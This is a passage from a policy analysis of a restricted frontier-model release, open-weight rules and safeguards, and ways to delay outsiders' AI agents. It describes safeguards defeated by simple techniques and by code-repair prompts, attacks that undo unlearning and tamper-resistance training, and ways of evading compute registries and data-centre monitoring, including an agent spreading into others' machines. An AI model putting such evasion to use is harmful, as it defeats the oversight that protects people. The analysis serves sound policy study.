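The lead would not shrink in this way if the follower agreed to stop too. But both countries would keep adding chips during the pause, so either could advance faster if it secretly broke the agreement. In Gan's baseline, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors then have less time to detect cheating and must check more often, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. With Gan's illustrative costs, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring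 extends the agreement to almost 32 months. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost no agreement would work even at the start.

Drexler's plan would probably take years, and the outsiders a services regime is trying to stay ahead of have not agreed to its rules. If those rules slow research inside the regime for that long, they will shorten the lead that was supposed to give defenders time. To avoid this, members would have to keep improving their private models at full speed while selling only bounded services, but that would also bring forward the date when those models are good enough to build dangerous agents from.

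## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as a test

No frontier developer has tried improving a private model at full speed while selling only bounded services. The closest case, though narrower, is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything as good. A rival closed model came close to its hacking ability within a month, and an open-weight model did so in just under five months.

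### Who received the model

Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's reason: AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Others suspected that it was marketing. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which people recalled GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had announced but held back on safety grounds.

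The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. The listed price of Mythos Preview was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than eight times what Moonshot later charged for Kimi K3.

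On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Partners were supposed to use the model only for defense. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's published safety documentation, explains that automatic classifiers monitored partners' requests for misuse but did not block them. The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models that April could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, despite not being on the access list.

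### What ended the exclusivity

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| April 30 | AISI publishes a test in which GPT-5.5 does about as well | 23 |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations | 56 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
| July 27 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | 111 |
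| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 143 |
| November 4 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, so it must have developed the ability independently. But the April 30 comparison probably made the two models look closer than they were. Epoch AI points out that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version.

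AISI's results changed in a way that fits this explanation. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that the model completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. By May, Mythos Preview was completing it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

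Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by June 23 a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, on key benchmarks. If Mythos Preview ever had a clear lead over every closed competitor, that lead lasted eleven weeks at most.

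Anthropic ended part of the exclusivity. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5, after testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak," a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, describes the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 declines risky hacking requests or passes them to a Claude Opus model, while Mythos 5.1 is less strict and available only to vetted users. The June release therefore gave the public most of the model's general ability while withholding much of its hacking ability.

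Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order was probably a response to a demonstration in which someone got around the safeguards by asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that GPT-5.5 could do the same and that defenders used such help every day. A model can't fix a flaw without finding it, so a safeguard that blocks the search for flaws also blocks repairs. The interruption was temporary, and Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to the public by September 1.

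### How long open weights took

The best available estimate is that open-weight models took about seven months to match Mythos Preview's general ability. Raschka counts only public models, so this estimate uses Fable 5 in place of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's score on November 4, 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

This comparison may make the wait look shorter than it is. Fable 5's results can include answers from its weaker fallback model, as they did in Moonshot's tests. An open-weight model that matches Fable 5's score may therefore still be behind Fable 5's underlying model.

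Anthropic was trying to restrict hacking ability, and GLM-5.3 is the leading open-weight model in that area. Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, Fasano and colleagues recalled Anthropic's warning that other developers would build models like Mythos Preview and wrote that "those models have now arrived." They found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

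Anthropic has an interest in presenting a competitor's unguarded model as dangerous, though it gains nothing commercially by admitting that a free model does what its restricted one does. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, uses the more cautious word "nears," which fits the benchmark results better. ExploitBench, the test with 41 flaws in a browser's code, measures how far a model gets from a known flaw toward full control of the target:

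| Model | Availability | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights, June | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights, July | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights, August | 54.4% |
| Leading US models in July, average | Closed | 76.2% |
| Mythos 5 | Closed, vetted users only | 78.0% |

The scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from Z.ai's announcement, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The others come from the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best open-weight score more than doubled in about ten weeks but was still well below that of Mythos 5, which is only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

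Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, by 84.5% to 83.8%. That result means little, because CyberGym requires only a crash rather than a working attack, and Epoch AI considers it nearly saturated. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 remained behind the leading closed models in tests by the security firm Irregular.

On October 16, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months, which doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Six to seven months before that report was mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes the launch of Mythos Preview. But six to seven months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights was late January to late February, when the best closed model for hacking was no better than Claude Opus 4.6.

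The results for the Kimi models don't settle the question either. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with leading American models that they did not name. However, AISI's separate results on the 32-step network attack allow a direct comparison. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview in AISI's first test and 16 for Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 was therefore close to the level that closed models had reached in February, before Mythos Preview. No published test appears to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview on hacking. Moonshot announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), so the model's general scores are a poor guide to how well it would do on such a test.

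Counting from April 7, open-weight models thus took a little under five months to come close to Mythos Preview at hacking. After eight months, no published result shows one fully equal to it. Anthropic had already been testing the model for about a month by April 7, so its own head start was at least a month longer.

The approximate match came sooner than expected. On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, closed models would have been expected to reach its level around November, and open-weight models some months later. Apparently, a jump at the frontier can spread faster than the earlier trend would suggest.

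A model weaker than Mythos Preview can also cause trouble. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla was a Glasswing partner, so even a defender with early access could be exposed between publishing a fix and delivering it.

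### What defenders did with the time

By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. At 21 organizations Epoch AI examined, the number of such flaws entered in public records was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems) in less than three weeks.

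Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. In its June announcement, Anthropic did not say how many flaws had been fixed, and described checking, reporting and patching them as the new bottleneck. Mosk's study is more encouraging, because companies with early access kept up with the extra flaws.

It is less clear that partners needed Mythos Preview to find these flaws. They also received a large amount of free computing, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as extensively. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl is an extreme case because its code is among the most heavily checked in the world.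 Most software would have had more flaws left to find, but older models could have found more there too.

Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in judging which flaws were real and serious. It could try to build a working attack, and success is strong evidence that a suspected flaw matters. Screening out false alarms this way saves scarce human work. If checking a report takes two hours, confirming 10,000 real flaws takes 20,000 hours when every report is correct and 40,000 when half are false alarms.

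### Useful months or excluded defenders

Among defenders with access, the first partners had a head start of about 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and the June group had at most 87. If deploying a defense takes six months on average, with the same chance of finishing each day, an organization in the first group had about a 54% chance of finishing one in time, and one in the June group had about 38%. Both groups had more than the 63 days an average software repair takes.

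The restriction wasn't responsible for all of that time. Z.ai had to train its own model whatever Anthropic did, and selling Mythos Preview through an interface would not have given Z.ai the weights. In April, Anthropic could instead have waited for Fable 5's safeguards before giving the model to anyone, and the first partners would have started 63 days later. Or it could have sold the model to everyone at once, with weaker safeguards, and given attackers the same 63 days. A general release would also have given distillers a better model to learn from.

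The program offered little direct help to most defenders. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The program's roughly 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of them. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai used this to argue for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Hugging Face's response team ran into this problem in July, when commercial models refused to help.

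However, counting organizations exaggerates the exclusion, because when the Linux Foundation or Microsoft repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Excluded defenders also had other tools for finding flaws, including GLM-5.2 from mid-June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms had found GLM-5.2 comparable to leading American models at this task.

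The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. The model's largest measured lead was in building working attacks. Defenders use that ability mainly to confirm and rank flaws they have already found, while attackers need it. Withholding the model therefore probably hindered attackers more than it hindered excluded defenders. This argument would be weaker if attackers had an equally good substitute within weeks, but GPT-5.5 was less capable at exploitation and its public version had safeguards.

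The restriction probably gave the people securing widely used software two useful months, while moderately disadvantaging everyone without access. Most of the remaining time before GLM-5.3 was due to the usual lag of open-weight models. The evidence is too thin to say how many attacks the restriction prevented. GPT-5.5's public release caused no catastrophe, which suggests that a wider release of Mythos Preview might not have either, but the two models were not equally dangerous.

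### How far the case resembles a services regime

Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but those users still got an agent. The company described the model as its most capable yet for "coding and agentic tasks," and partners could let it work through a large program on its own. Under a services regime, partners would have bought something narrower, such as a scan that returns a list of flaws and proposed repairs. The case therefore tests whether a developer can keep an ability from outsiders for a while. It provides no evidence about whether defenders could do the same work with bounded services, or whether customers would accept such services.

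The same model found flaws, repaired them and built attacks, so there was little or no time when protective tools existed without dangerous ones.

A services regime could keep a model's capabilities exclusive for longer than Anthropic did alone. If the regime had also bound OpenAI, the first comparable model outside it would have been GLM-5.3, and the exclusive period would have been about 143 days instead of 23.

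The defensive work would be much harder, though. Glasswing partners could respond to the threat of break-ins by changing code and sending out updates. Developers can patch a browser several times in five months, but rebuilding a power grid's control systems would take longer, and building the physical defenses in Drexler's plan would take longer still.

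## Rules and safeguards aimed at open weights

Even a services regime that bound every closed developer would lose its exclusivity once an outsider published a comparable model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. To keep that exclusivity for longer, governments would have to stop developers from publishing such models, make the published ones less dangerous, or control the hardware that runs them. By December 2026 the United States, the European Union and China had all considered or passed rules affecting open weights, but none had banned their publication.

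### The American debate over a ban

American law gives the government little control over published weights. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a January 2025 rule would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

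In 2025 the Commerce Department therefore considered acting against the companies that publish the models, by adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The list mainly restricts what Americans may sell to a company, not what they may download from it, although SiliconANGLE writes that listing the developers would effectively have banned American companies from using their models without a license. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face, an American company, still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

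The department also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked the rules, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The idea came back in July 2026, the month Kimi K3 was released. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. The options under discussion were sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. Silicon Valley objected, and the administration backed off for the time being. Officials told CNN, in a story carried by KRDO, that no ban was being prepared.

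None of these measures would have delayed outsiders much. A Chinese developer cut off from American hosting sites could publish on a Chinese one, and people elsewhere could download the model the same day. Sanctions might leave the developer less money for its next model, which would lengthen the lag somewhat, but they would not affect models already released.

The administration's voluntary testing of frontier models before release also leaves out open weights. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that officials were considering including them. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer that discovers a problem later can withdraw a closed model but not weights that others have already downloaded.

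Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that were not yet law in mid-October. H.R. 10670 would forbid federal agencies to use Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would apply to the Defense Department and also cover "derivative models," including those fine-tuned, distilled or merged from a restricted model.

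On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The two chairmen compare these models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. They expect the models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into other products. They write that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

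The chairmen's most relevant example is a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October. Citing public reports, they say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, this is one of the few known crimes in which someone used an open-weight model as a hacking agent.

Their remedies would mostly protect American buyers from hidden flaws and from depending on a foreign supplier. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts twelve recommendations, such as barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. Such measures would not affect a criminal who downloads the same model. The recommendations also include an American open-weight program, and a bill that Congress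 advanced in September would promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). Either could add another publisher of capable models, which would tend to shorten the lag.

### What European law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the models. It exempts developers from both duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source license, along with information on the model's architecture and use.

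The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk." Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Whether or not the developer of such a model publishes the weights, Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A common approximation for the number of operations is

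operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Kimi K2 has 32 billion, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would cross the threshold if trained on about 16 trillion tokens. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

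The delay is probably short for a developer that complies. British and American testers produced their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its announcement and the release of its weights, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The Act allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but withdrawing an open-weight model only prevents new downloads from the official source.

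A developer can also avoid the European market. Meta's 2025 license for Llama 4 excluded people and companies based in the European Union from using its multimodal models, while anyone elsewhere could download the same files.

### China's draft controls

Chinese rules could have a larger effect, because without Chinese releases the shortest lag at the end of 2026 would have been nearly four months longer.

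*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The official proposal in October was much milder. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies but excluded any already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

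A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry explained the draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licenses, so in most cases they could publish as soon as they filed the paperwork. Selling access to a model through an interface, an app or a website would not count as exporting it. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

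The prohibition's effect depends largely on how officials apply it to general models. GLM-5.3 can write working attacks, but so can any model that is good enough at programming. China would have to stop publishing its best models if the prohibition covered all of these, but there would be almost no effect on the lag if it covered only systems built for attack. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions other prohibited entries that are clearly narrow, such as models trained on sensitive state data. Public comments closed on November 15, and companies only have to register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

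Some Chinese scholars want stricter limits. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier scheme from Chen Bing of Nankai University, under which developers would register basic technology with a regulator, undergo a security assessment for frontier technology, and in principle never publish technology that bears on national security. Huang Li would forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone learn to make biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems.

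In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Chinese officials have a reason to wait because their country's models trail American ones. If an American model turns out to be dangerous, they may have about six months to block a comparable Chinese release. Webster also asks whether they would really let criminals get a model as capable as Mythos. About two weeks after the article appeared, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at hacking. Chinese officials either judged the risk acceptable or didn't act in time.

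### What a ban would cost

Open weights have benefits that closed services don't fully replace. Researchers need them to examine what happens inside a model, to retrain it and to repeat an experiment after the developer has moved on to a newer version. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Much of the work on making open models safer also requires weights to test.

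A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patients' or customers' records never leave the building. It can also keep using the model if the supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or loses permission to sell it. Customers of a closed model lack that protection, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang similarly argue that a domestic closed model would keep data in China and avoid foreign control, but its owner could still cut off service.

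Open weights also increase competition. Customers can compare many hosts selling the same open model, which holds down prices for closed ones. Brookings argues that open weights also let anyone build a scaffold for a specialized task that the original developer would never get around to. It opposes banning Chinese models because a ban would invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate. An industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) argues for an open American ecosystem on the grounds of competition and control over one's own technology. Some companies making such arguments sell cloud computing or chips, and so gain when more people run models, but the arguments don't depend on that.

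Even companies that sell closed models don't openly call for a ban on open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "Open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good," as SiliconANGLE reports. The disagreement is over which capabilities are dangerous and who should decide.

Defense is the benefit most relevant to Drexler's plan. Thousands of organizations, including those that no developer would have selected for early access, can use an open-weight model to inspect their own systems. A ban would also leave a few companies and governments in control of the strongest agents. Drexler wrote that superintelligence gives a party overwhelming power only if no one else has it, so a rule that kept others from catching up for years could itself be dangerous.

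Most of these benefits don't require the newest model. Researchers can learn a great deal from a six-month-old model, and a hospital can use one to summarize its records. A delay would do more harm to price competition and cyber defense. Holding back a few dangerous models for several months would therefore preserve most of the value of open weights, while a permanent ban would give up much of it.

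### Release according to tested risk

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model only as far as tests show is safe. Government AI institutes would work with specialists in areas such as biology to set thresholds and test methods. Developers would still release most models with open weights. They could restrict a model above a threshold to vetted researchers, as some medical databases do with genetic data, or let researchers experiment with it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might eventually be too dangerous to open even partly.

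The tests have to account for how an outsider could modify the model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Testing only the original model would mainly have shown how often it refused. The researchers concluded that even the modified version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "high" capability.

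Thresholds also need a margin for later improvements. Suppose better scaffolds and further training eventually add as much ability to a published model as four months of progress at the frontier. A model four months short of the dangerous level would then be too risky to publish, even though it would pass every test at release.

A recipient of a vetted download might also leak the weights, as an employee of one of Mistral's customers did with miqu, and the restricted tier would then become an open one. A sandbox avoids this by keeping the weights on the developer's servers, but users such as hospitals and foreign governments then lose the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive to them.

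Tiered release binds only the developers that adopt it, so outsiders can get a capable open model as soon as the least cautious developer publishes one. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons and kept it closed, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on an overall benchmark index.

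### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers could publish more models safely if the safeguards were part of the weights. Ordinary safety training doesn't achieve this, because it teaches a model to refuse some requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and a little retraining can undo the refusals. Özcan and colleagues point out that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose.

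One alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, did this for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, and the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

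The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on biology texts related to such weapons. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. But by the approximation above, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2022, could do in around nine hours. The filter therefore protects mainly by requiring an attacker to find the missing material and know enough to choose it well, which may be hard for a novice and easier for a state laboratory.

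The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. This is a serious weakness for agents, because an agent with a web browser can look up what was filtered out of its training data.

Another method, called unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. It takes much less compute than training a new model. But in a 2025 study by Zora Che and colleagues, attackers could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training, so the knowledge had evidently remained in the weights in some form.

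A third approach trains the model to resist retraining. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Özcan and colleagues consider promising but immature, repeatedly simulates an attacker. Let θ be the model's weights and a(θ) the weights after a simulated attack a. Training looks for weights that minimize

ordinary loss(θ) + λ × average over attacks of safety loss(a(θ))

The first term keeps the model useful. The second is large if an attack restores the dangerous ability, and λ sets how much this matters relative to usefulness. The weakness is that the average covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate. In late 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the attack, in some cases just a different random starting point, could defeat TAR.

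These methods apply to everyone who downloads the model, including people who ignore laws and licenses, but they have no effect on models whose developers don't use them. The delay they add ranges from hours, for a skilled attacker facing a weak method, to perhaps many months, for a novice who has to gather specialized knowledge.

### Why agency is harder to remove

Relatively few documents explain how to make a particular weapon, and most customers never need that knowledge. Hacking is harder to separate from a model's other skills, because finding and fixing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Moonshot says it reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a model that is still excellent at programming has most of what an attacker would need to train that ability back in.

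Agency is a set of skills rather than a topic. It combines planning, keeping track of progress, using tools and recovering from mistakes, and a model can learn parts of these from repair manuals, mathematical proofs, records of software projects and novels. A filter that removed every example of these skills would leave very little to train on and would ruin the model for programming and research, the work customers most want done.

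Developers could still leave out the agent training, so that outsiders had to do it themselves. Suppose the outsiders used 10,000 tasks, the number Z.ai started from, and made eight attempts at each. If each attempt took 200 steps, it would cost about $15 at Moonshot's prices, and generating all the attempts would cost about $1.2 million. Training on them would add to that, and the outsiders would need skilled staff, but free software exists for most of the process. A company or government might take a few months, and once one of them published the result, nobody else would have to repeat the work.

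This might add more delay than any other safeguard inside the weights, but developers have little reason to adopt it when their customers want agents.

### An international limit on training

A treaty could bind developers that no single country's law reaches. The most detailed proposal comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it under inspection.

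If an H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, sixteen would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so clusters too small to require registration could not break the limit quickly. A secret cluster of 1,000 could reach it in 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find such a cluster within a month, by tracking chip sales, watching for unexplained electricity use and encouraging employees to report violations.

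If it worked, such a limit could delay outsiders for years rather than months. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations when the treaty begins, a thousand times the limit, and better algorithms then cut this threefold a year. The requirement would fall to 10²⁴ after

ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

If AI sped up algorithmic research so that the requirement fell tenfold a year, this would take three years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, though compliance with that restriction is much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

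The limit would also apply to defenders. They would have to do their protective work with existing AI services unless the treaty made an exception for new ones, and any exception would allow another model that somebody could steal.

A treaty could also forbid members to publish the weights of models that test above a set level of danger, much as Huang proposes for China. Inspectors would easily notice a violation because anyone could see the published weights, but they might not be able to prove who uploaded an anonymous file. They would have even more trouble detecting a government that privately gave weights to an ally.

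No agreement can retrieve models that people have already downloaded. Training Kimi K2 took three times as much computing as the proposed limit would allow, and thousands of copies may exist. A treaty could still preserve a services-only window if it took effect while every published model was too weak to make a dangerous agent, even with later improvements. Retraining a downloaded model would also be hard to police, because it can be done with little computing. Renting an H100 for 1,000 hours might cost a few thousand dollars and provide about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, a seventh of the level at which monitoring would begin.

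Diplomacy in 2026 is far from producing such a treaty. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Twenty-nine countries have joined a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which Cheung and Wang describe as a way to give developing countries access to models. Its members joined partly to get more open weights.

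### Monitoring data centers

Governments could also try to control what people do with models they already have. Running an agent takes chips, and most people rent them, so a government could require cloud companies to check who their large customers are, report unusual workloads and cut off any customer whose agents attack others.

This would work best against very large numbers of agents. Suppose each data-center chip can run 20 agents at once and uses two kilowatts, including cooling:

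| Agents | Chips | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 8 | 16 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1 megawatt |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 megawatts |

A hundred megawatts is as much power as a small city uses, and very few companies could supply that many chips. Sixteen kilowatts is about what two home car chargers use. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the models at a scale that would threaten national security. The table supports that claim for a million agents but not for a hundred.

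Small deployments would also escape the treaty's chip registry. Six of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold Kimi K3, and together they have roughly the computing power of 14 H100s, just below the limit of 16. Agents are easier to spread across locations than a training run. Chips that train a model together usually need very fast connections, so they tend to be in one place. Separate agents exchange only short messages, so an outsider could rent eight chips from each of sixty companies without looking unusual to any of them.

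Cloud companies could catch more of these customers by reading what their machines process, but this would take away the privacy that leads many people to use open weights. They could instead look only at usage patterns, such as hundreds of identical servers that run day and night and constantly contact other computers, though many ordinary businesses would match that description.

Monitoring therefore can't delay an outsider's first agent, but it could delay someone secretly running thousands. If falling costs let the same hardware run three times as many agents each year, a hidden eight-chip server would go from 160 agents to 10,000 in about 3.8 years. That delay would help defenders only if a dangerous agent needed thousands of copies to do serious harm. A single capable agent could also break into other people's data centers and run more copies there, though it would be more likely to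 be noticed.

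## Whether a lead over outsiders' agents would be enough

Restricting open weights can delay outsiders' agents, probably by months, but can't prevent them. Drexler's plan might still work if defenders always had better AI than outsiders, because they could then contain outside agents instead of preventing them. Such a lead would help against attacks that defenders can prevent or recover from, but much less against a single attack that nobody could undo.

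### Drexler's case for coexistence

Drexler titled section 32 of his report "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability." He valued a period without such agents because it would give time to prepare for living with them.

Drexler's argument depends on the distinction he draws in section 31 between superpowers and supercapabilities. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking, strategy or social manipulation only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that is merely enormous by present standards. An agent that could break into any computer of 2019 would have a supercapability, but it would have a superpower only if nobody had already used similar AI to secure those computers.

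Drexler titled Section 33 "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed." He expected AI research to be so widely distributed that there would always be more AI capability outside any sealed box than inside it. Earlier writers had often pictured people trying to keep one very powerful system in such a box. Anyone who can build one system of a given level can build others, including some that check or oppose the first. Drexler conceded that people could also build systems that are "radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes."

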